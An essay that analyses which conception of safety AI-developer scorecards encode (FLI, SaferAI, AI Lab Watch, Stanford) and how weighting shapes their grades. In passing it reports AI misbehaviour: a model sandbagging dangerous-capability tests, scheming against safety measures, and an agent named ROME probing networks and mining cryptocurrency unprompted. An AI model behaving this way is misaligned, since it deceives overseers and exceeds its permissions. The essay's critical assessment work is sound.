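# Which Conception of Safety Do Ratings of AI Developers Encode?

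## Developer scorecards and the three meanings of safety

A developer scorecard is a published rating that compares AI companies, rather than single AI models, on safety or responsibility. Several nonprofits and university groups publish scorecards, and their results can differ greatly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), released in December 2025, a panel of experts gave the top grade, a C+, to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), released the same month, ranked IBM first with 95 points out of 100. It placed Anthropic in the middle group, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not rated IBM.

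Both results can be right, because the two groups asked about different things. FLI, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked among other things how well a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether it has a plan for controlling AI that outmatches people. The Stanford group counted how much a company discloses, for instance about the data and computing power behind its main model. They also scored different sets of companies. The Stanford group scored thirteen, while FLI looks mainly at those with the most capable models. Cumming (2025) called FLI's list "the eight major AI companies globally" in FLI's announcement of the results, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

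Anyone who wants to know which AI company is safest has to find out what the rater means by "safe". Some raters mean readiness for a catastrophe. Others mean avoiding the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy violations and self-harm linked to chatbots. FLI grades companies on both and averages the grades.

### Who publishes the ratings

The main raters are these:

- FLI grades the companies at the frontier of AI development on everything from tests for dangerous capabilities to user privacy, and the latest edition is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July.
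- SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scores companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when those appear.
- AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, began, according to the launch post *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, as a list of things AI companies should do for safety, with a verdict on how far each company does them.
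- Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.
- Ranking Digital Rights scores technology and telecom companies on how their policies affect privacy, freedom of expression and access to information, and its Ranking Digital Rights (2025) edition on big technology firms covered more than 300 aspects of company policy.
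- Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit concerned with children and media, rates AI products for the risk they pose to young people; Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk".

Most of these projects are still active. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, but AI Lab Watch's to September 2025, and AI Lab Watch looks dormant. The Transparency Index last appeared in December 2025, but that doesn't show it has ended, since its three editions so far came out seven and nineteen months apart. Common Sense Media was still issuing ratings in 2026, including a rating of "Unacceptable" in *AI Toys* (2026).

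Ranking Digital Rights became an independent initiative in April 2026, after two years under the World Benchmarking Alliance. It has since published a new edition on twelve telecom companies (Ranking Digital Rights, *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps*, 2026). It has so far only planned a programme on companies that sell generative AI (Ranking Digital Rights, *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, 2026), so it does not yet run a scorecard of AI developers. Common Sense Media does not run one either, because it rates products. Both are still included in this comparison because they show what a rating looks like when the rater starts from human rights or from children.

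### How a scorecard differs from a benchmark

A benchmark scores a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts or tasks. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, for example, measures qualities such as fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour in language models. A scorecard covers the organisation behind the model. Much of what matters about an organisation never appears in a model's output, such as whether an employee can report a danger without losing their job, or who has the authority to stop a release.

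*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that measurement in AI has concentrated on the technology, and that companies need to be measured more because their decisions shape it. The two kinds of measurement overlap. FLI judges companies on indicators, each a single question or measure, and groups these into six domains that each receive a grade. Four of the indicators are themselves model benchmarks, including HELM Safety, and all four belong to the Current Harms domain.

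### How raters make one

Making a scorecard takes six steps: choose the companies, choose the indicators, gather evidence, score it, weight the scores and publish. Not every rater follows that order, and the rater's idea of safety can influence each step.

A scorecard's results depend partly on which companies it includes. For its 2026 edition, FLI consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and looked at which firms kept investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study behind SaferAI's ratings, covers the twelve companies that had published a safety framework after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. A company could therefore avoid coming last in that study by not publishing a framework. The French company Mistral promised one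 but did not publish it, so it has no score there, while FLI ranked it last of nine in July 2026. Cohere did publish a framework and came last in SaferAI's table with 8%.

The three raters also use different indicators. The Stanford group asks how much water a company used to train its model and what it pays the workers who produce training data. SaferAI asks whether a company has stated the maximum risk it will accept. FLI asks whether a company runs controlled experiments on how far its AI helps people do serious harm. On these indicators, a company could score well with any one rater and badly with the other two.

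Raters also differ in the evidence they use. SaferAI used to consider every public document, but now reads only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish far more than small ones, which could bias the scores. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with good internal practices but sparse documentation may therefore score below one with worse practices and better documentation. FLI collects company documents, research papers and news reports, and in 2026 it also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. When a company discloses little, FLI still has trouble telling whether it is doing little about safety or just not reporting what it does.

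SaferAI's own researchers score each of 65 criteria from 0% (the framework does not mention the matter) to 100% (it meets the highest possible standard). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives its evidence to outside experts, seven of them in 2026, who grade each domain in their field from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). FLI acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

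Weighting, meaning how much each indicator or domain counts toward the overall grade, can decide which developer ranks first. SaferAI fixes its weights in advance and groups its criteria into four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance), each worth a quarter of the grade. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four, an average of 34%. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%, an average of 33%. Anthropic scored higher only on treatment and governance. If governance were excluded and the other three dimensions were weighted equally, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%.

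FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer can weigh one far more heavily than the rest. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the final grade, even though existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten.

Raters also differ in how much they publish about how they reach their scores. SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, whereas FLI publishes the averages and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. AI Lab Watch publishes percentages, but its author has doubts about them. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote of the site, "I mostly see it as a collection of information". When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they were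 much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That is probably true, but nobody in the thread answered another reader who asked what a score of 100% would mean.

### Three conceptions of safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three ideas of what the field of AI safety is about. They ask which research projects belong to the field, and the same question can be asked of each indicator in a scorecard.

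On the broad conception, called "The Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems, regardless of how large the harm is or how soon it will come. Work against a hiring tool that discriminates counts, and so does work against an AI system that helps terrorists make a pathogen. The conception excludes work that has some other aim. For example, some people hold that anyone subject to an automated decision is owed an explanation, whether or not the explanation prevents any harm. Work done for that reason falls outside safety, as do questions of who may legitimately hold power over others.

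In the catastrophic conception, AI safety is entirely or mainly about preventing catastrophes from advanced future systems. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or loss of control over an AI system. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This conception covers the pathogen example but excludes the hiring tool example or treats it as marginal.

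The engineering conception defines AI safety by its methods. On this view, it is a branch of safety engineering, which aims to reduce harm from engineered systems of every kind. Its practitioners identify hazards (the ways in which using a system could go wrong), estimate how likely each one is, and propose measures to reduce the total risk. The field therefore includes software that detects when an AI system is receiving inputs unlike those it was built for. It excludes the philosophical argument that almost any sufficiently capable agent would have reason to gather resources and power, because nobody reaches that argument by engineering methods, even though it is one of the main reasons people give for fearing a catastrophe.

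These conceptions don't run from narrow to wide, because the catastrophic conception restricts which harms count and the engineering conception restricts which methods count. A rater can therefore hold both, and SaferAI comes close to doing so. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they apply them only to policies on catastrophic risk.

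The Stanford index is harder to classify. Wan and colleagues call transparency a public good and want it for better corporate governance, less harm to society and more competition. Of these aims, only reducing harm clearly fits the broad conception of safety. A rating can therefore be about responsibility and still fall partly outside all three conceptions.

### Stated and operative concepts

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad conception is the best one, but they also claim that many people who profess it do not act on it. They explain this using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the manifest, or stated, concept that people take themselves to be applying and the operative concept that actually determines how they sort particular cases.

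As evidence, they say that many AI safety researchers would agree, if asked, that the field is about preventing harm from AI, but that people in the field often treat research on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal or as a separate subject. They point out that even Wikipedia's article on AI safety first defines the field as covering accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk.

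A scorecard shows both the stated and the operative concept of safety unusually clearly. The rater's introduction and mission statement express the stated concept. Readers have to infer the operative concept from the rater's choice of companies, indicators, graders and weights. Suppose a rater promised to cover every harm from AI but asked companies only about biological weapons and loss of control. Despite its broad stated concept, its operative concept would be limited to catastrophic harm, whatever its staff believed.

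A gap in a scorecard can have a practical explanation. FLI does not grade companies on how much they spend to protect their models from theft, but this doesn't show that it thinks theft unimportant, because companies rarely disclose the figure. The absence of IBM is also ambiguous. Choosing companies by the capability of their models suits a rater worried about catastrophe, since new dangers would probably appear first in the most capable systems. It is less suited to assessing present harms, because a mediocre model can still discriminate against job applicants. But it is also a convenient way to keep the list short. Because a single choice of this kind shows little about a rater's operative concept of safety, a series of choices that all point to the same concept is much better evidence.

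This section asks which conception of safety each rating encodes and whether encoding it turns the rating into advocacy. Whichever conception a rating encodes, that does not by itself make it advocacy, because nobody can grade companies on safety without deciding what counts as safety. Wanting companies to change is not enough either, since all the raters want that. Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will put reputational pressure on companies, and Wan and colleagues want theirs to encourage disclosure. Ranking Digital Rights names advocacy among its roots, along with journalism and research. Common Sense Media uses its AI page to ask readers to write to their governors in defence of state AI laws.

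Three groups have nonetheless made the charge against ratings of AI companies: AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use; accelerationists, who think faster AI development is good and most safety restraint does net harm; and some of the rated companies. To justify it, they would have to show something more specific, for example that a rater's goals have distorted its grades, or that it has presented one disputed idea of safety as the only one.

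## The case for rating catastrophic risk alone

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch grade companies only on how they prepare for disasters, and give no credit for fair hiring tools or careful handling of user data. Zach Stein-Perlman explains the choice on the front page of AI Lab Watch (2025): "I'm worried about future powerful AIs causing an existential catastrophe." SaferAI's statement of purpose, which appears in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, cites the belief of Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Yoshua Bengio, the three most cited AI researchers, that AI could contribute to the downfall of societies.

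If the worst outcome is bad enough, even a small chance of it can outweigh a great deal of ordinary harm. A company's privacy record would then be a poor guide to what matters most, and averaging its scores for privacy and catastrophic risk could produce a decent grade despite a serious failing on catastrophic risk.

### Irreversibility, neglect and clarity

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should prepare far in advance because catastrophes may be irreversible, not just severe. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because people investigated accidents and changed their practices afterwards. An AI-enabled biological weapon, or the loss of control over an autonomous system, might leave no chance to do this. AI abilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, so a danger may arise before safeguards are ready. An advanced system might also defeat the checks, for instance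 by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Markets may not reward this preparation. Stelling and colleagues expect the promise of AI to create strong competitive pressure to put speed ahead of safety. Anthropic cited similar pressure in February 2026, when it replaced its safety framework with a version that no longer committed it to pausing on its own if safeguards fell short. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem: the level of catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. SaferAI hopes public scores will counter this pressure, because a company's reputation affects whom it can hire and how regulators treat it.

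The argument that the law neglects catastrophic risk still has some force, but it is weaker than it used to be. Courts mostly act after a harm. Families have brought wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google over chatbots and suicide, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Governments, however, have started to act earlier. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and the EU has a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security.

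Defenders of a narrow rating can reply that the California law relies heavily on what companies write for themselves, so someone still has to judge whether those commitments are any good. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that a year after the law passed, California still had choices to make about how to implement it.

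The last argument is that a narrower rating is clearer. When SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, its founder, Siméon Campos, said they were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk, as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Stelling and colleagues read only safety frameworks, which lets them examine each one in more detail. A company with a low score can look up the criterion, read the reasoning and see what to change.

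### From a company's policy to a score

SaferAI started by describing what good risk management would look like and then turned that description into a rating. In its announcement of the underlying scheme, SaferAI said that it had borrowed concepts from other areas of risk management, partly to generalise intuitions that AI safety researchers had reached independently. An early version graded companies out of 5, and SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that all of them were far from the 4 that marked strong practice. The current version has 65 criteria in four parts:

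- **Risk identification** covers which dangers a company looks for, whether it searches for dangers nobody has named yet, and whether it works out step by step how each one could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept and how it will know when it is near the limit. SaferAI wants pairs of thresholds. One might be a level of hacking ability, and the other the share of attacks on the model's safeguards that may succeed. If a model reaches the first, the company must meet the second or stop.
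- **Risk treatment** covers security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, evidence that the system will not itself act dangerously, and continued monitoring of all of these.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

Researchers score each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The steps are smaller at the two ends because, they argue, distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Companies score higher for "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance, then two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

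The four parts count equally, but the weights within each part vary. For example, decision-making makes up 25% of the governance score and transparency only 5%. The researchers set these weights by their own assessment of how much each item matters for managing risk. On a few criteria, a company can reach the same goal in different ways, and SaferAI uses the better result.

Amazon's score on the first criterion shows how this works. The criterion is whether a framework covers the main risks in the research literature, and the checklist has four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including through AI that does AI research by itself. Amazon's framework has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The researchers scored it 25%, their grade for a partial answer, because it leaves out manipulation and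 other loss-of-control risks. They also wrote that it leaves out nuclear and radiological risks. That claim looks like a mistake, since Amazon's weapons threshold covers both and the researchers list that threshold directly below.

This criterion makes up half the score for a group on known risks. The other half depends on whether the company justifies what it leaves out. Amazon got 0% on that, so its score for the group is 12.5%. The group counts for 40% of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total. Amazon's 25% on this criterion therefore contributes 1.25 percentage points of its overall 18%, and raising it to 50% would add another 1.25. The apparent mistake matters little here, and readers can find it only because SaferAI publishes its reasoning.

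### What the companies scored

| Company | Overall | Strongest part | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance, 49% | Analysis, 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treatment, 38% | Analysis, 28% |
| G42 | 24% | Governance, 38% | Identification, 17% |
| Meta | 21% | Analysis, 27% | Governance, 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treatment, 27% | Governance, 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treatment, 28% | Identification, 7% |
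| Amazon | 18% | Treatment, 23% | Identification, 11% |
| xAI | 16% | Identification, 22% | Treatment, 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance, 23% | Analysis, 11% |
| Magic | 11% | Analysis, 14% | Treatment, 8% |
| Naver | 10% | Governance, 18% | Identification and analysis, 7% each |
| Cohere | 8% | Treatment, 12% | Analysis, 5% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. To see what is already feasible, they imagined a company that matched the best score any company got on each criterion. It would get 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It would get 75% in governance, which suggests that good practices exist and most companies haven't adopted them, but only 39% in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this well for AI.

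G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, and SaferAI had helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this several times. A company that had help from its future examiner has an obvious advantage, though this doesn't make the score wrong.

The scores have also changed in ways that are hard to explain by changes at the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), which gives July 2025 scores on the same criteria, Meta had 33% for risk identification and OpenAI had 27%. In the later paper, Meta has 23% and OpenAI has 32%. Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised their frameworks during the analysis, so the changes for Meta and OpenAI probably come from the scoring. This is a problem for a rating meant to track progress against a fixed baseline.

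The table also predates SaferAI's update of July 2026, and Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced in February. The old policy scored 50% on the criterion about pausing development when safeguards fall short. If that fell to 0% and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points, more than its lead of roughly one point over second-placed OpenAI. This is not a prediction of the new policy's score, because the new policy changed other things too.

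### Engineering methods, catastrophic subject matter

Most of SaferAI's criteria are not specific to catastrophic risk. Internal audits, named risk owners and protection for employees who report problems would be just as useful to a bank worried about discriminatory lending. These methods come from the engineering conception of safety.

Ratings take their subject from the catastrophic conception of safety, mainly because of the documents raters choose to read. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it first studied dealt with dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that copy themselves. A rater who reads only these documents will find little about bias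 or privacy.

SaferAI could have marked companies down for that gap under its first criterion, but it doesn't. The criterion refers to surveys of AI risk by Weidinger and colleagues (2022) and Slattery and colleagues (2024). Both surveys include discrimination and privacy, but neither harm is on SaferAI's own list of main risks. A company could therefore get a very high score without any evidence of how its models treat different groups of people or what it does with their data. Stelling and colleagues say plainly that they are assessing policies on catastrophic risk, so the result isn't a general safety grade.

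The two conceptions are partly in tension, because engineers in established industries can often estimate how likely a failure is from past failures, while the argument from irreversibility is about disasters that have no such record and would do too much harm for companies to learn from them. SaferAI nevertheless has a criterion for stating acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, and all twelve companies scored 0% on it. Companies might be avoiding a commitment, or they might not know how to produce a credible number. Stelling and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they suggest that risk analysis for AI may need methods that don't exist yet.

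### AI Lab Watch: the same worry, different evidence

Stein-Perlman shares SaferAI's concern with extreme risk but looks at what companies do as well as what they promise. In July 2025, two months before its last update, the site had seven categories:

| Category | Weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Anthropic, 44% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Google DeepMind, 8% |
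| Boosting safety research | 14% | Anthropic, 68% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Anthropic, 12% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Google DeepMind, 5% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | Anthropic, 35% |
| Planning | 6% | Google DeepMind, 26% |

Scheming means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare to catch such systems, especially when using them internally. The security category is also forward-looking and concerns protecting models from the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Safety research counts only if it focuses on extreme risks, so a company could publish a lot of good work on fairness and get no credit for it.

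Anthropic came first overall with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. Meta got 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Nearly four-fifths of Anthropic's points came from risk assessment and research. It scored 3% on scheming, the category with the second-largest weight.

Stein-Perlman weighted each category by its current importance for safety and by how much the available evidence reveals about it, and calls both the weights and the scores "largely judgment calls". When readers of the launch post questioned the numbers, someone who had worked on the site's design replied that the numbers help people find where companies differ most. That is a good defence of the site as an index to information, but it doesn't justify treating 27% as a measurement.

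Even when raters consider only catastrophic risk and have nearly the same idea of safety, they can disagree about which company is better. Meta was 16 points behind Google DeepMind on AI Lab Watch but one point ahead of it in SaferAI's table. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence considered: Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. Other raters also give credit for research and published test results.

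### Do better documents mean less risk?

SaferAI's scores matter for safety only if companies with better frameworks pose less risk. Stelling and colleagues treat this as an assumption and leave it to others to test how closely companies' practices match their written commitments.

A company might not keep its written commitments. xAI committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Companies can also change their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. And a company might keep every promise and still be unsafe. SaferAI scores whether a process exists rather than how good it is, so a company that set its danger threshold far too high would still get credit for having one.

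SaferAI has answers to some of these objections. Its researchers chose practices that they think companies ought to document publicly, so if a company keeps excellent safeguards secret, outsiders have only its word for them. They also hope that fines like California's will push companies to do more of what they document. The fines may do that, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that smaller developers promise more than their larger rivals because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

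Testing models directly avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported in November 2026 that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of succeeding. But no test of a model can show whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a release, or whether the board would hear about a problem. Document ratings are useful for those questions. They are best read as a measure of a company's public commitments, which are some evidence about risk but do not measure it.

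### Where does a catastrophe begin?

A rating that covers only catastrophes needs a way to tell them from other harms, and the companies in SaferAI's study set very different thresholds. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed five hundred people would exceed xAI's threshold but probably not OpenAI's. Lawmakers have added their own definitions.

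OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if, among other conditions, the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that nobody could respond in time or put it right afterwards. This condition is more principled than a number, because it fits the argument from irreversibility and gives a reason to leave out many present harms. If someone kills themselves after a chatbot encourages it, the death is permanent, but the company, the courts and the public can still act to prevent further deaths.

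But the same reasoning excludes much of what SaferAI counts. Plane crashes have often killed more than a hundred people, and aviation learned from those accidents. A defender could answer that an AI-designed pathogen that killed a hundred people might easily have killed millions, so it makes sense to guard against both outcomes with the same measures. That answer works well for pathogens but less well for fraud, where losses usually build up over many separate scams, giving banks and police time to respond. Yet Meta's framework lists widespread economic damage from scams as a catastrophic outcome, and SaferAI gave Meta 75%, the highest score of any company, for describing what it was trying to prevent.

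## The FLI AI Safety Index and the case for one combined grade

A rater who counts every harm from AI doesn't have to decide where a catastrophe begins. FLI comes close to counting every harm. It grades companies on user privacy, deaths linked to chatbots, tests for biological weapons, and plans for controlling AI that outmatches people, and then averages the results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for treating all of these as one subject, although they were writing about a field of research, not grades for companies.

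### The argument for a broad conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety we should use, whatever people mean by the term now. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. They think the choice matters because the boundaries of a field affect which projects get funded and which experts governments listen to. In their view, a good concept should explain why the standard examples of AI safety research belong to one field, and using it should help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

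Philosophical work on whether agents would seek power shares no method with software that spots unusual inputs, but the broad conception explains why they belong in the same field, since both aim to prevent harm from AI. The catastrophic conception explains the field less well because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Making a model resist malicious inputs, for example, has no special connection with catastrophe. The engineering conception leaves out the philosophical work. A concept broader than the broad conception would include projects that don't aim to prevent harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to see what would then unite the field.

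They also argue that small and large harms often lie on a continuum. A language model's training text can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb. An AI system that helped a government permanently disempower its citizens would do a larger version of the damage to democracy that researchers on social harms already study.

For the test of harm reduction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and consults experts solely by how much harm they can help prevent. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two exclude useful projects before comparing their merits.

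They have more practical worries about a field devoted to future catastrophes. Researchers who experiment on today's models would have to argue that their results will carry over to future systems. If two teams ran much the same experiment, only the team that already believed in the catastrophic conception would be likely to make that argument and so count as doing AI safety. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation, which critics call safety-washing.

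Someone worried about extinction might object that the unrestricted community would neglect catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a community that chooses on merit will put it first anyway. If it doesn't, as they suspect, giving it priority was making people less safe.

### Where the argument is weak

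Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare an ideal community with more realistic ones. Their unrestricted community chooses purely on merit by definition, so it could hardly do worse than the community focused on catastrophes, which has the faults of real institutions, such as gatekeeping and safety-washing. A real community would have to guess how much harm each project might prevent, and its guesses would be much less accurate for an event that has never happened than for a biased hiring tool.

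It would probably favour work whose results it could check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist. Work on catastrophic risk could then get too little support even when it deserved priority, so setting aside some money and attention for it would be a reasonable precaution. But a protected programme can also continue long after the evidence counts against it. Their reply doesn't show which of these mistakes is more likely.

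The continuity claim is right about some harms, but harms with the same cause may need different remedies. Training a model not to write slurs won't necessarily stop a skilled biologist from getting help with a pathogen through a series of innocent-looking questions.

Loss of control used to seem like a danger that could not occur on a small scale. Recent events suggest that it can, which helps the case for one combined grade. The Future of Life Institute reports that while Alibaba was training an experimental agent called ROME, the agent probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, all without being instructed to. Alibaba's firewall caught it. The incident was minor, but an AI system acting on its own against its owner's interests is what people who fear loss of control have in mind.

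The bigger problem is that Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument for one field of research gives a good reason for a scorecard to cover all kinds of harm, but no reason to combine the scores into one grade. Medicine includes both heart surgery and dermatology, but a hospital's average grade for the two wouldn't help anyone with a heart condition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want people to compare projects on their merits, whereas a formula that weights every domain equally sets the priorities in advance.

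FLI chose its format because it wants results that both specialists and general readers can use, and a single letter is easy to report. But a combined grade lets a company make up for one failing with an unrelated strength. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, though telling people a lot about a system doesn't amount to a plan for controlling it. FLI also publishes the domain grades, so careful readers can ignore the average.

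### How FLI arrives at a grade

For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. These are the grades in the Future of Life Institute's table:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
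| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

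FLI's written summary differs slightly from this table. It gives OpenAI a C+, but the table and the scorecard on FLI's website both give it a C. The summary also says that no company exceeded a C- for existential safety, but the best grade in the table is a D+. FLI seems to round down. OpenAI just missed the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Anthropic just missed the 2.7 needed for a B-.

Dividing a domain's sixth of the overall grade equally among its indicators gives each indicator a nominal weight:

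| Domain | Main subjects | Indicators | Nominal weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on them | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies on dangerous capabilities | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very capable AI | 4 | 4.2% |
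| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, public policy | 10 | 1.7% |

User privacy is one of the nine indicators of current harms, so it nominally counts for about 1.9% of the grade. Each existential safety indicator counts for about 4.2%, more than twice as much. Falling from an A+ to an F on privacy alone would lower a company's overall grade by 0.08 points, while the same fall on one existential safety indicator would lower it by 0.18.

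Anthropic's privacy record got worse. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised the company for not training its models on user data. The next month Anthropic changed its terms, and it now trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. All nine companies in the 2026 edition train on at least some users' inputs by default. Anthropic's overall score still rose slightly, from 2.64 before the change to 2.67 in the next edition.

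### Why the weights are only nominal

These figures assume that reviewers treat the indicators in a domain as equally important, but FLI lets each reviewer decide how to weight them. Since FLI doesn't publish individual grades, nobody outside FLI can work out the real weights.

The grades for Google DeepMind and xAI on current harms show how unequal those weights can be. Google DeepMind got a C, which on FLI's scale means occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly under control. xAI got an F, for widespread failures and uncontrolled serious harms. Yet xAI's model matched Google's average score on three of the four safety benchmarks and beat it on the fourth. Neither company lets outsiders download its best model, and both train on user data by default.

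A C starts at 2.0 and an F ends below 0.7, so Google DeepMind and xAI were more than 1.3 points apart. If all nine indicators counted equally, their differences would have to add up to nearly 12 points. Only watermarking, safety incidents and military use remain to account for this gap, so Google DeepMind would have needed close to an A+ on all three while xAI got close to an F. That is very unlikely, because Google has faced wrongful-death lawsuits and has a deal for classified military work.

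Reviewers must have given some indicators much more than a ninth of the weight, and their comments suggest that safety incidents were among them. They criticised xAI for the mass production of sexual images, including images of minors. FLI gave them one estimate that xAI's Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children.

Reviewers cannot change how much each domain counts, so the Current Harms grade makes up a sixth of the total however seriously they take an incident. If Anthropic had scored zero in Current Harms, its overall score would have fallen only to about 2.2, which is still a C.

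A domain can also affect the order of the companies less than its weight suggests. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety and none got more than a D+, so that domain can account for at most 0.28 points of the difference between any two overall scores. For current harms, the gap between the best and worst companies accounts for at least 0.33 points. Existential safety therefore mainly lowers every company's score and separates the companies less than current harms does.

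### Fairness inside the averages

No indicator is specifically about fairness, which is measured only as part of general benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark has five tests, one of which (BBQ) measures social discrimination. TrustLLM scores models on six qualities, including fairness. If every part counted equally, BBQ and the TrustLLM fairness score would together make up about 0.7% of a company's overall grade. AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse improper requests, may add a little more through its group of legal and rights-related risks.

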